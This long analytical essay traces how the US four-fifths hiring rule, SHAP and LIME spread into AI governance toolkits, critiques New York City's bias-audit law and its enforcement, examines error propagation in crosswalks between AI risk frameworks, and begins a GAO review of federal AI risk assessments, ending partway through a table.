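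A reviewer who extracts only a risk's name and description for a new catalogue omits the original paper's citations. If one of those citations was invented, the catalogue will still repeat the claim it was supposed to support. Software that checks whether references exist could catch the invented citation in the original paper but not in the catalogue, where it would find only a correct reference to that paper.

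## The four-fifths rule from US hiring guidance to AI audits

The four-fifths rule lost most of its caveats as people copied it from one document to another. US agencies adopted it in 1978 as a rough first check on hiring. Programmers later built its 80% threshold into fairness software, governments mentioned that software in AI toolkits, and New York City made the underlying ratio the core of a mandatory audit.

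### The original rule

In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled that a hiring requirement can be illegal even if the employer applies it to everyone alike. The employer in that case, Duke Power, required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with doing the job, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. Lawyers call this effect disparate impact or adverse impact.

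Four federal agencies then issued joint guidelines on employee selection in August 1978. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination. The guidelines compare selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants that the employer selects:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

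If an employer hires 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) states that enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and a ratio above 0.8 as no such evidence. It then lists exceptions:

- A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying.
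- A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant.

An employer can still win a case when a practice has a clear adverse impact. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, US Department of Justice, 2026) describes three steps in the current law. The applicant first shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. The impact ratio is relevant only to the first step.

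### What the ratio can hide

Suppose a screening tool accepts 99% of group A and 98% of group B. The ratio is 0.98 / 0.99, or about 0.99, so the tool easily passes the four-fifths rule. But members of B are twice as likely to be rejected (2% compared with 1%). If the tool instead accepted 2% of A and 1% of B, the ratio would be 0.5 and the tool would fail badly, although the gap is one percentage point in both cases.

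Tools that accept nearly everyone therefore pass the four-fifths rule easily. This matters more outside hiring, where the harmful outcome is often rare. A bank's fraud detector that wrongly blocks 1% of one group's payments and 2% of another's would also score 0.99 if someone applied the ratio to the payments it lets through.

Small samples cause false alarms. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection. With ten applicants in each of two groups, the lower selection rate will be less than 80% of the higher one about 56% of the time, by chance. With 100 applicants in each group, this still happens about 11% of the time.

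In large samples, by contrast, a tool can pass the rule even when chance can't plausibly explain the gap between groups. If a tool selects 50% of one group and 45% of another, the ratio is 0.90, which passes. With 10,000 applicants in each group, that gap is about seven times its standard error, and 500 fewer people are selected from the second group.

The 1978 text deals with both sample-size problems through its exceptions. A program that only checks whether the ratio is below 0.8 does not.

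### How the rule got into software

Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, a review for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, identified three fairness packages that use the 80% benchmark:

- **Aequitas**, from the University of Chicago, draws on research from 2018 that suggests the benchmark for measuring disparities.
- **BlackBoxAuditing** bases its "repair process" on research from 2015 that turned the benchmark into a measure of disparate impact.
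- **AI Fairness 360**, which IBM developed and gave to a Linux Foundation project in 2020, cites the same 2015 research in the documentation for its "Disparate Impact Remover".

The remover edits a model's data so that the values are more alike across groups, while keeping people in the same order within their own group. At full strength, a woman who scored better than 70% of women would get the same score as a man who scored better than 70% of men. In 1978 a low ratio was a reason to investigate whether a test predicted job performance, but the software can raise the ratio without that investigation.

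Companies that sell hiring software also adopted the rule. Kaye and Dixon cite a 2019 study of 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring assessments, three of which explicitly mentioned the rule. That use is at least close to the rule's original purpose, but the EEOC's chair warned in June 2023 against relying on the threshold alone. She called it "a check" that investigators use at the start, and said smaller differences in selection rates could also be unlawful.

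In 2022, Watkins and colleagues argued that the four-fifths rule is only one part of disparate-impact law, so programmers were wrong to treat it as the definition of disparate impact. I find this persuasive, because the software leaves out the employer's justification and the search for a better alternative, which can decide a case. The ratio can still be useful. A developer who calculates 0.6 has reason to investigate, though a result of 0.85 wouldn't prove that her tool is lawful or fair.

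### The World Privacy Forum's review

Kaye and Dixon looked at more than 30 documents and pieces of software, mostly from governments and international organisations, and finished their research in October 2023. They examined in detail the 18 that fully met their definition of an AI governance tool, which is anything used to map, measure or manage AI risks in a way that puts trustworthy AI into practice. These included Canada's impact questionnaire and Singapore's testing software.

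They flagged seven of the 18 toolkits (39%) for mentioning, recommending or incorporating fairness measures based on the four-fifths rule or either of two methods for explaining AI decisions, SHAP and LIME.

| Toolkit | Fairness measures | Explanation methods |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's standard bidding terms for AI projects | None | LIME |
| Inter-American Development Bank's data science handbook | None | Shapley values, the basis of SHAP |
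| India's Responsible AI approach document | None | SHAP, LIME |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore's Veritas Initiative | Four-fifths rule, Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 | SHAP, LIME |
| Singapore's AI Verify | AI Fairness 360 | SHAP |
| US Government Accountability Office's AI framework | AI Fairness 360 | None |
| OECD's catalogue of AI tools | Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, BlackBoxAuditing | SHAP, LIME and related methods |

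Only four of the seven toolkits have any connection to the four-fifths rule, and only one, Singapore's Veritas, names it. The other three are connected to it through software, so someone who searched the toolkits for "four-fifths" would miss them. An official who recommends AI Fairness 360 may not know that part of it relies on a US employment rule.

The 39% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a bare mention was enough for a toolkit to be counted. The US Government Accountability Office only gave AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance to consider, and the package includes several methods unrelated to the four-fifths rule. An earlier Veritas document warned that SHAP and LIME "may themselves introduce bias", which is the sort of caution Kaye and Dixon want. The 18 toolkits also weren't a random sample, so the percentage may not apply to other toolkits.

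Later accounts stated the review's finding more strongly than the review did. The review counted toolkits that "mention, recommend, or incorporate" a disputed method. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), published in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, Kaye said that 38% "included faulty AI fixes". Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, wrote that more than a third had "critical flaws". Andrews also reported that three tools explicitly referred to the four-fifths rule. Those three are the software packages, but a reader could easily take them for three of the 18 toolkits.

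### SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. A bank might use them to find out whether income or debt did more to lower an applicant's credit score. Both work with any type of model, which helps explain their popularity.

SHAP uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each player gets the average amount they add, taken over every order in which the players could join. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the output being explained and a baseline.

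The result depends on which inputs the analyst counts as players. Suppose an applicant's experience adds 12 points to her score and her postcode adds another 12. Shapley's formula gives each input 12. Suppose the analyst then adds the name of her neighbourhood, which carries the same information as the postcode, so either one is enough to add the 12 points. The formula now gives 6 to postcode and 6 to neighbourhood, while experience keeps its 12. An auditor who worries that postcode is a proxy for race would see its apparent importance halve, although location matters as much as before.

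LIME, introduced in 2016, creates random variations of one case, records the model's responses, and fits a simpler model to them. A second run can give a different explanation for the same decision because the variations are random. Other research found that people can manipulate LIME's explanations.

Both methods are typically used on a single decision, and both approximate a complicated model with a simpler one. Kaye and Dixon warn that this can mislead people about how the complicated model works. They also cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools couldn't accurately describe what the scores meant. Some trusted the tools because they were popular.

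Kaye and Dixon group SHAP and LIME with the four-fifths rule as "off-label, unsuitable, or out-of-context", but the problems differ. Using the four-fifths rule in a Singaporean bank is off-label because US agencies wrote it for hiring. SHAP and LIME were designed to explain AI models, so a toolkit that recommends them for that purpose is recommending their intended use, and the criticism is that they may explain models badly.

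How serious this is depends on the user. A developer looking for mistakes in a model can treat a SHAP score as a clue and test it, but a rejected applicant who is given the same score as the reason for her rejection usually can't test it. For high-stakes decisions, some researchers recommend choosing models simple enough to understand directly.

### Replies and later changes

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had the most flagged entries, with 15 in its catalogue (the three fairness packages and 12 explanation tools). Karine Perset, who leads its work on AI governance, told Andrews that the OECD agreed with the concerns, but that it can't vet every tool and doesn't endorse the ones it lists. The OECD was working on a way for people to report problems with an entry.

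That is a reasonable defence for a catalogue, but a general disclaimer doesn't tell a user which entries have known problems. A short warning beside AI Fairness 360 would be more useful. Kaye and Dixon recommend that toolkits state the contexts in which people should and shouldn't use each method. I don't know of any later count of toolkits that have added such warnings or dropped the methods.

A toolkit on the list of seven can still be good overall. Kaye praised Chile's, which tells public bodies buying an AI system to choose the fairness measures themselves instead of leaving that to the vendor.

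The bigger change came on 9 June 2026, when the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of the law, including the original 1978 guidelines, was unconstitutional. It argued that holding employers liable for unequal results alone pushes them to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. It objected in particular to the evidence the guidelines require from an employer whose test has an adverse impact. The opinion doesn't mention the four-fifths rule by name, and it still accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

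The opinion also treats a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. On that view, a US employer could be liable for intentional discrimination if it used software such as the Disparate Impact Remover to raise its ratio.

The opinion doesn't have the force of law, and employers can still lose disparate-impact cases, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* predicts that some employers will still be tempted to cut back on four-fifths calculations.

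The EEOC also plans to rescind the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but no final rule had appeared when the National Law Review described the plan. The rescission would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. The Labor Department has the same text in its own rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

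Repeal wouldn't remove the 80% benchmark from software either. A developer in Singapore who installs Aequitas has no particular reason to track changes in US employment law, and might keep using the threshold after its main author has withdrawn it.

### What New York's bias audits calculate

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for hiring or promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The department has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

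An independent auditor calculates impact ratios from historical data on the tool's use by this employer or, in some circumstances, by others:

1. The auditor groups people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.
2. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives them scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for everyone.
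3. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

The employer then publishes a summary with the ratios and the sources of the data, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

The combined groups correct a weakness that Kaye and Dixon discuss under the name "fairness gerrymandering". In this invented example, each group has 100 applicants:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Both |
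|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60 | 40 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 40 | 60 | 100 of 200 |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The ratio is 1.0 when groups are compared by race alone or by sex alone. When they are compared by race and sex together, it is 40 / 60, or 0.67, for Black women and for white men.

The rule for scores introduced a new weakness. An earlier draft compared groups' average scores, but the city replaced this with the share of each group scoring above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that neither measure can reliably detect bias, because neither captures differences across the whole range of scores. It reports that both can fail on real recruitment data as well as in theoretical examples.

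Suppose 100 men and 100 women get scores, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. But the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, who are all men, so the ratio for the actual selection is zero.

The city copied the federal ratio but set no pass mark, at 0.8 or any other level, so an audit under Local Law 144 shows only that someone calculated the ratios. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to interpret the evidence. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although its use may still violate other discrimination laws.

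A good argument for having no pass mark is that a fixed threshold of 0.8 would have failed fair tools with few applicants and passed unfair ones with many, as in the examples above. But without a threshold or a significance test, applicants have to interpret the ratios themselves, and readers who know the federal rule may apply 0.8 anyway.

Auditors can do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practising auditors, adds criteria for governance and risk assessment, which they consider necessary for a rigorous analysis of disparate impact. So two audits under the same law can differ greatly in depth. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected audits under the law while building compliance software for Eticas. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), identifies problems with the ratios,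 the reliability of the data and the inclusion of demographic groups.

### Problems with enforcement

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's definition, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, the tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, the most important factor, or able to override conclusions from other factors. An employer can say that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview, and outsiders can't easily check that claim.

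This makes compliance hard to measure. A company that hasn't published an audit might not use a covered tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might be breaking the law, and someone checking its website can't tell which.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". In a summary reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), his office reported that the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

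*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 in the same group. The department received only two complaints about these tools, but complaints are a poor measure of how many employers comply, because only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to report a problem reached the right place. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting.

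Better enforcement would fix only some of the problems with these audits:

| Problem | Origin | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios near 1 can hide a doubled rejection rate | The 1978 formula | Publishing rejection rates too |
| Chance can produce a low ratio in a small group | The formula, without the 1978 exceptions | Adding a significance test |
| The median can hide differences among top scorers | New York's rule for scores | Using the employer's actual cut-off |
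| Employers decide whether the law covers them | New York's definition | A broader or clearer definition |
| Officials miss violations and misdirect complaints | Enforcement | Better inspections and complaint handling |

If the department caught every violation, more employers would publish audits, but the tool whose top 20 scores all belonged to men would still get a ratio of 1.0. A better formula would also not help applicants whose employer never commissions an audit.

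## Crosswalks between frameworks and how their errors add up

An employer that has paid for a bias audit in New York may want to reuse the results for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or for EU AI Act compliance. To see where they fit, it can use a crosswalk, a table that matches items in one framework to items in another.

Sharing records across frameworks can save a lot of work. Dhiman describes companies where the security team works towards ISO/IEC 42001, the engineers follow NIST's framework and the lawyers study the AI Act, each with separate inventories and risk registers. In Dhiman's example of a bank that scores borrowers, the same model documentation, bias tests, decision logs and assessment of effects on fundamental rights serve all three purposes.

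To reuse evidence like this, the bank has to know how two items correspond, and many crosswalks leave that out. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), NIST's guide for cybersecurity and privacy documents, gives the example of a link between one standard's "Identity Governance" control and NIST's "Account Management" control. A reader can't tell from the link whether the two are equivalent, one is part of the other, or one has to come first.

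### Kinds of link

The NIST guide offers five relations from set theory. Eticas and others use SKOS, a vocabulary for linking lists of concepts on the web. The *SKOS Reference* from W3C, the main web standards body, defines it. The examples below are invented, and the SKOS counterparts are approximate.

| NIST relation | Example | Nearest SKOS type |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | "Leaks of personal data" and "disclosure of personal data" | Exact match |
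| Subset | "Leaks of email addresses" and "leaks of personal data" | Broad match |
| Superset | "Leaks of personal data" and "leaks of email addresses" | Narrow match |
| Intersects | "Leaks of personal data" and "cyberattacks" | Close or related match |
| None | "Leaks of personal data" and "energy use" | No link |

Whether evidence about one risk also covers a linked risk depends on the direction of the link. For example, thorough evidence about leaks of personal data also covers email addresses, but evidence about email addresses alone doesn't cover phone numbers or medical records.

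W3C calls two concepts an exact match if people can use them interchangeably in a wide range of search applications, and a close match if they can do so in some. Audits need a much stricter standard. A search for "privacy" can usefully return documents about security, but passing a security test doesn't show that a company respects privacy.

The relation also depends on what the mapper compares. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish between comparing the wording of two items, their meaning, and the results of carrying them out. Two of NIST's requirements about managing credentials differ only in the order of their last few words and in whether they use "users" or "individuals". They intersect when compared by wording, but are equal when compared by meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people. A crosswalk that doesn't state the basis of comparison could correctly list either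 relation.

### Joining two links

Comparing each of 18 frameworks directly with every other would take 153 crosswalks. Mapping each framework to one central taxonomy takes only 18, but comparing two frameworks then requires combining their links to the taxonomy, and many pairs of links can't be combined.

| A and B | B and C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| A equals B | Any relation | The same relation as between B and C |
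| A is a subset of B | B is a subset of C | A is a subset of C |
| A is a superset of B | B is a superset of C | A is a superset of C |
| A is a superset of B | B is a subset of C | A and C overlap, since both contain B |
| A is a subset of B | B is a superset of C | Nothing |
| A intersects B | B intersects C | Nothing |

For example, privacy harms intersect with cyberattacks, because a hacker may steal medical records. Cyberattacks intersect with physical injuries, because a hacker may take over a factory robot. It doesn't follow that privacy harms have anything to do with physical injuries.

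Joining a subset to a superset is an easy mistake when the central taxonomy has broad categories. Fraud and biological weapons both fit under "misuse", so a crosswalk through that category would connect them, even though a test for one provides no evidence about the other.

W3C's rules are even stricter than those of set theory. Only exact matches are transitive, so if A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, software may conclude that A exactly matches C. Close matches aren't transitive because W3C wanted to avoid "compound errors". Broad matches aren't transitive either, although if A has a broad match to B and B has one to C, it would be inconsistent to label A and C as merely related.

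Some links in IBM's Risk Atlas, a taxonomy of AI risks, would cause errors if someone used them to equate risks from other frameworks. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin et al., 2025) shows the taxonomy's entry for hallucination, which lists NIST's "Confabulation" and OWASP's "Overreliance" as related risks. Both links are reasonable, but confabulation is a model stating something false, while overreliance is a person trusting a model too much. If a company treated the two as equivalent and tested only for invented facts, it would miss cases such as a recruiter putting too much trust in a biased ranking that contains no invented facts.

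These examples assume that every link is right. Suppose instead that a chain has three links, each with a 90% chance of being right, and that errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. For two links, as in a comparison through a central taxonomy, it is 81%, and for five it is 59%.

Errors in a crosswalk probably aren't independent, since an expert who misunderstands a term is likely to misplace it repeatedly. If each of three links has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right ranges from 70%, if their errors never occur together, to 90%, if they always do. Even three correct links may not establish any relationship between the items at the two ends.

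### What the Eticas mappings support

Galdon Clavell and colleagues label their mappings to 18 frameworks with SKOS types. They claim that mapping the leakage of personal data once "discharges evidence against all seven regimes at the conceptual level". These are the seven:

| Framework | Matching item | Match |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents | Control A.6, on preventing leaks of personal data | Exact |
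| MIT AI Risk Repository | Subdomain on privacy leaks | Exact |
| AIR 2024, a catalogue of risks | Clause on personal data | Exact |
| IBM's Risk Atlas | Revealing personal information in output | Exact |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Data Privacy | Close |
| Data Privacy Vocabulary, a W3C group's list of terms | Unauthorised data disclosure | Close |
| EU AI Act | Article 15(5), on confidentiality attacks | Narrow |

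"Regime" is too strong a word for at least four of the seven items on this list. The MIT repository, AIR 2024, IBM's atlas and the vocabulary only name and organise concepts, and nobody submits evidence to them. The AI Act is the only law among the seven, and its match is narrow. Complete evidence about leakage would cover the attacks in the matched article as far as they cause leaks, but the worked example tested only one mechanism on one type of personal data.

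The qualification "at the conceptual level" limits the claim. An auditor can use the mapping to find which parts of seven documents to read, but not to show that a test result satisfies any of them.

Eticas also describes the Data Privacy Vocabulary as a bridge to the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, which its taxonomy doesn't map to directly. Using that bridge would mean combining a close match with another link, and under SKOS you can't infer a link between the taxonomy and the GDPR from those two.

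Galdon Clavell and colleagues list ten mappings for unequal outcomes across eight frameworks, of which nine are close matches and one is a broad match. They count Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, which bans social scoring, as a close match. But in the same section they call it "a distinct and narrower anchor" and name Article 10, on data governance, as the general provision on bias.

If the article is narrower, the label should be "narrow match". I doubt this label is right either, because social scoring and unequal outcomes for protected groups seem to overlap, with neither containing the other. For example, a scoring scheme could punish people unfairly for late payments while affecting every protected group equally.

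The label matters if a compliance tool acts on it. A hiring system that selects too few women may need better data and testing, but a compliance tool that treats close matches as equivalent could flag it as a banned practice. The compliance tool could also make the opposite error and accept a test of selection rates as evidence that a system does no social scoring.

### Matching a harm to an activity

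Some links connect different kinds of things, such as a harm and a company activity. For example, a close match for unequal outcomes is control A.5.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, which is about conducting an impact assessment. A company could assess its hiring tool carefully, find that it rejects too many disabled applicants, and keep using it. The company would have good evidence that it did the assessment, but the harm would continue.

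Galdon Clavell and colleagues say they avoided exact matches here because a harm and an activity are "not the same kind of thing". I would use "related match" instead of "close match", which still treats the two as interchangeable for some purposes.

They also apply the rule inconsistently. AIUC-1's control A.6 is an activity too, but they list it as an exact match for leakage. Exact matches are transitive and work in both directions, so software could conclude that the control is interchangeable with IBM's risk of revealing personal information. A company might then mark the risk as addressed because it has installed a filter, however often the filter fails.

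The NIST guide has a better option for such pairs, which is to record that one item "supports" the other. The mapper can add whether the supporting item is an example of how to achieve the other, an integral part of it, or a step that must come before it. For example, an impact assessment supports the prevention of unequal outcomes but isn't equivalent to it. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way that B supports C, so a mapper can't simply combine these links into one from A to C either.

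### How details disappear

A detailed crosswalk is easy to simplify by deleting the relation types, but recovering them requires comparing the items again. Eticas's coverage map uses one symbol for both exact and close matches, and a category gets that symbol if any of its subcategories has such a match. The map marks ISO/IEC 42001 as having strong coverage of bias but doesn't show that the match for unequal outcomes is to an impact assessment.

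For version 1.4.0 of its taxonomy, Eticas left match types off the public mappings and kept the full version internal. The 2026 paper does give the types for its two worked examples, and it describes the mappings as the current best alignment, which Eticas's auditors review by hand. It doesn't give a figure for how often two auditors choose the same type.

Renaming a category can also make a correct match label wrong if the category's scope changes too. Eticas broadened its category for leaks of personal data to include confidential business information. An exact match between that category and a control on personal data should then become a narrow match, because the control covers only part of the new category. Anyone who follows the redirect from the old name to the new one needs to check whether the match label is still correct.

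### Dhiman's crosswalk and NIST's

Dhiman is more cautious about equivalence than Eticas. In a paper from August 2026, Dhiman places the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 side by side in eight areas, such as data governance and human oversight, so that a company can keep one library of controls. But the paper also identifies three differences that a crosswalk can't remove:

- **Legal status.** A voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't establish that a high-risk system complies with the Act, which is binding.
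- **Subject.** A company-wide data policy may satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, but it doesn't show that a particular system's training data meets Article 10 of the Act.
- **Idea of risk.** The Act assigns a risk level mainly by checking a system's purpose against a list. NIST's framework asks users to measure risk in context.

Under the last of these, software that decides which medical scans a radiologist sees first can be legally high-risk even if careful measurement suggests that little risk remains. Dhiman recommends recording both results, along with the ISO assessment, instead of averaging them. I think this is right, because the legal duties apply whatever the measurement shows, and the measurement is still useful to the hospital.

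The table of eight areas is less precise than the argument around it. It has no relation types, and some entries are as vague as "Annex A oversight controls". The row for human oversight also places a duty beside a risk, listing the Act's duty to provide oversight next to NIST's "Human-AI configuration", one of the twelve risks in the Generative AI Profile. Dhiman hasn't yet tested whether the scheme reduces duplicated work or finds more gaps, but proposes to do so on real systems.

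Official crosswalks can be just as brief. NIST hosts one between its AI framework and ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management. It lists ISO clauses beside each of NIST's four functions, without relation types. Clause 5.4.1, on understanding the organisation and its context, appears under both "govern" and "map". Both placements may well be correct, but a company that has followed the clause can't tell from the crosswalk how much of either function it has completed.

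Another crosswalk on NIST's website covers the draft edition of ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on impact assessments, although ISO published the final edition in 2025. The crosswalk also has a row for NIST's outcome on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST deletes that outcome, as the White House instructed, the row will refer to a deleted outcome.

These crosswalks work well as an index. Someone who knows the NIST framework can quickly find the relevant ISO clauses and read them. Scarfone and colleagues recommend untyped links for this purpose, or when a mapper has little time.

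### How often the links are right

I know of no study in which several experts independently mapped one AI risk framework to another and compared the links and relation types they chose. *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Voicu, 2026) provides the closest evidence, but it tests mappings made by a language model. The model mapped 20 of the 243 AI control objectives published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, to FAIR-CAM, which classifies controls by whether they limit losses directly, keep other controls working, or support decisions.

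| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with one human expert | Kappa of 0.847 |
| Agreement with existing crosswalks joined through a third framework | 7 of 11 controls |
| Telling apart pairs with similar wording but different roles | 3 of 8 pairs |
| Same answer after a harmless rewording | 79% |

The expert labeled only FAIR-CAM's broad domains, so the excellent kappa measures agreement only at that level. Voicu also reports a kappa of 0.924 for the human and three runs of the model together. Half of the six pairs compare one run of the model with another, so I would ignore that figure.

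The model did worst on pairs in which one control assesses a threat and the other resists it. Both controls mention attacks on AI models, but monitoring an attack doesn't stop it. A company that confuses the two could count a monitoring report as a safeguard.

The agreement in 7 of 11 cases is the only direct measurement here of a joined crosswalk, and it doesn't show which route was wrong in the other four. Voicu attributes those four disagreements to crosswalks that interpret the same control differently. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 31% to 89%.

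Voicu's model at least followed the structure of FAIR-CAM. It invented no categories and broke none of 82 structural rules. Software can easily check such rules, but a link can satisfy all of them and still be wrong.

Other studies measure easier or different tasks. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), GPT-4o sorted harms reported in the news into MIT's seven domains and scored an F1 of 0.90 against human labels on a sample of 300. F1 combines the share of a category's cases that the model finds with the share of its choices that are correct. Choosing among seven broad domains is much easier than deciding whether one specific control is a subset of another.

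Software that always chooses the nearest category also produces a match when no category fits. *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs* (2026) matched risks from company filings to 140 categories and found that the similarity score alone wasn't enough to detect the bad matches. It therefore used a language model to review every match. With an AI framework, always choosing the nearest category would hide the missing categories that a completeness check should reveal.

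*LITMUS* (2026) describes a tool that links uses of AI to risks. Three experts judged 50 of the tool's records, and the paper reports a high rate of agreement with the majority of the experts. Because the experts marked proposed answers as correct, incorrect or unclear, this check can catch wrong links but not links the tool never proposed.

IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus is the most developed public tool for linking risk frameworks. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes nine taxonomies connected in one database. A user who describes a medical chatbot gets a list of likely risks, and can select "Confabulation" to see safeguards, tests and related risks from other taxonomies. The project stores its mappings in SSSOM, a shared table format for such links (Bagehorn and colleagues). The software, now called AI Atlas Nexus, includes an example that generates a crosswalk between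 two taxonomies.

Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to the online demonstration and positive informal feedback, but neither IBM paper gives an accuracy figure for the mappings. A wrong mapping could do more harm in this tool than in a printed table, because the tool uses the mappings to suggest safeguards.

The evidence for the MIT repository, one of the nine taxonomies, has a similar gap. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally tested whether independent users can reliably classify new risks with their categories, so nobody yet knows how much error a crosswalk through those categories adds.

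### When to rely on a crosswalk

The accuracy a crosswalk needs depends on its use.

| Use | What the link has to show | Can users join links? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant passages | Any real connection | Yes, if they read the passages |
| Reusing evidence for a whole requirement | The tested item equals or contains the requirement | Only if every link is equal or a superset in that direction |
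| Reusing evidence for part of a requirement | Which part the two items share | Not without comparing the end items directly |
| Claiming that a system complies with the AI Act | No crosswalk is enough | No |

For the last use, a company needs evidence that the system meets the Act's own requirements. A harmonised standard can help, but its legal effect comes from the Act, not from the similarity of two texts.

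Scarfone and colleagues recommend that mappers write down the mapping's intended users, its purpose, the kinds of item it covers, its direction, and how complete it will be. They also recommend that mappers give a reason for each link and ask other experts to review a representative sample before mapping the rest. With the reasons written down, a reviewer could have questioned the social-scoring match without guessing why Eticas chose it.

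Making a crosswalk can also improve the frameworks. Comparing two documents item by item exposes vague wording, duplicates and differences in detail, and Scarfone and colleagues urge mappers to report these to the documents' owners. If an entry in one document has no counterpart in the other, the second document may be missing a category.

A crosswalk needs to give the date of each framework version it maps, as well as the reasons for its mappings. Golpayegani and colleagues worked through seven versions of the AI Act, from the 2021 proposal to the final 2024 text, while building their vocabulary of AI risks. Further amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026. They later merged the vocabulary into the Data Privacy Vocabulary through a consensus process, so other specialists could object to its terms.

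A company that inherits a crosswalk with no record of such a review can check a random sample of the links itself. If 10% of the links were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain no errors only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so finding none is good evidence that fewer than 10% are wrong. A sample of 10 is too small, because it would contain no errors about 35% of the time.

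## One template's omissions in 17 US government risk assessments

In late 2023 a US agency wrote a template for assessing AI risks, and other agencies used it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then checked the finished assessments against its own list. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes the clearest documented case of a template's gaps reappearing in assessments.

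### The template

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required agencies to assess the risks of AI to critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking. The first assessments were due within 90 days, by 29 January 2024, and new ones every year after that. Nine agencies share responsibility for the 16 infrastructure sectors. They produced one assessment for each sector and a separate one for elections, 17 in all.

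The agencies sent their assessments to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). CISA, the DHS agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, gave the agencies the template in December 2023, so they had about eight weeks at most to use it. CISA offered the template "for consideration", and agencies were free to add to it.

The template had sections for the assessment method, the uses of AI and their risks, and ways to mitigate those risks. A companion document sorted risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in design or implementation. Neither document covered how likely a risk was, how high the overall risk was, or which mitigation addressed which risk.

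### What GAO found

GAO chose six activities that a sound risk assessment should include. It drew them from federal guidance, including a 2012 NIST guide to risk assessment, and checked them with experts, some of them at DHS. GAO rated an activity "fully addressed" if the assessment contained every element of it and "partially addressed" if the assessment contained only some.

| Activity | In the 2023 template? | Fully addressed | Partially | Not at all |
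|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the method | Yes | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | Yes | 17 | 0 | 0 |
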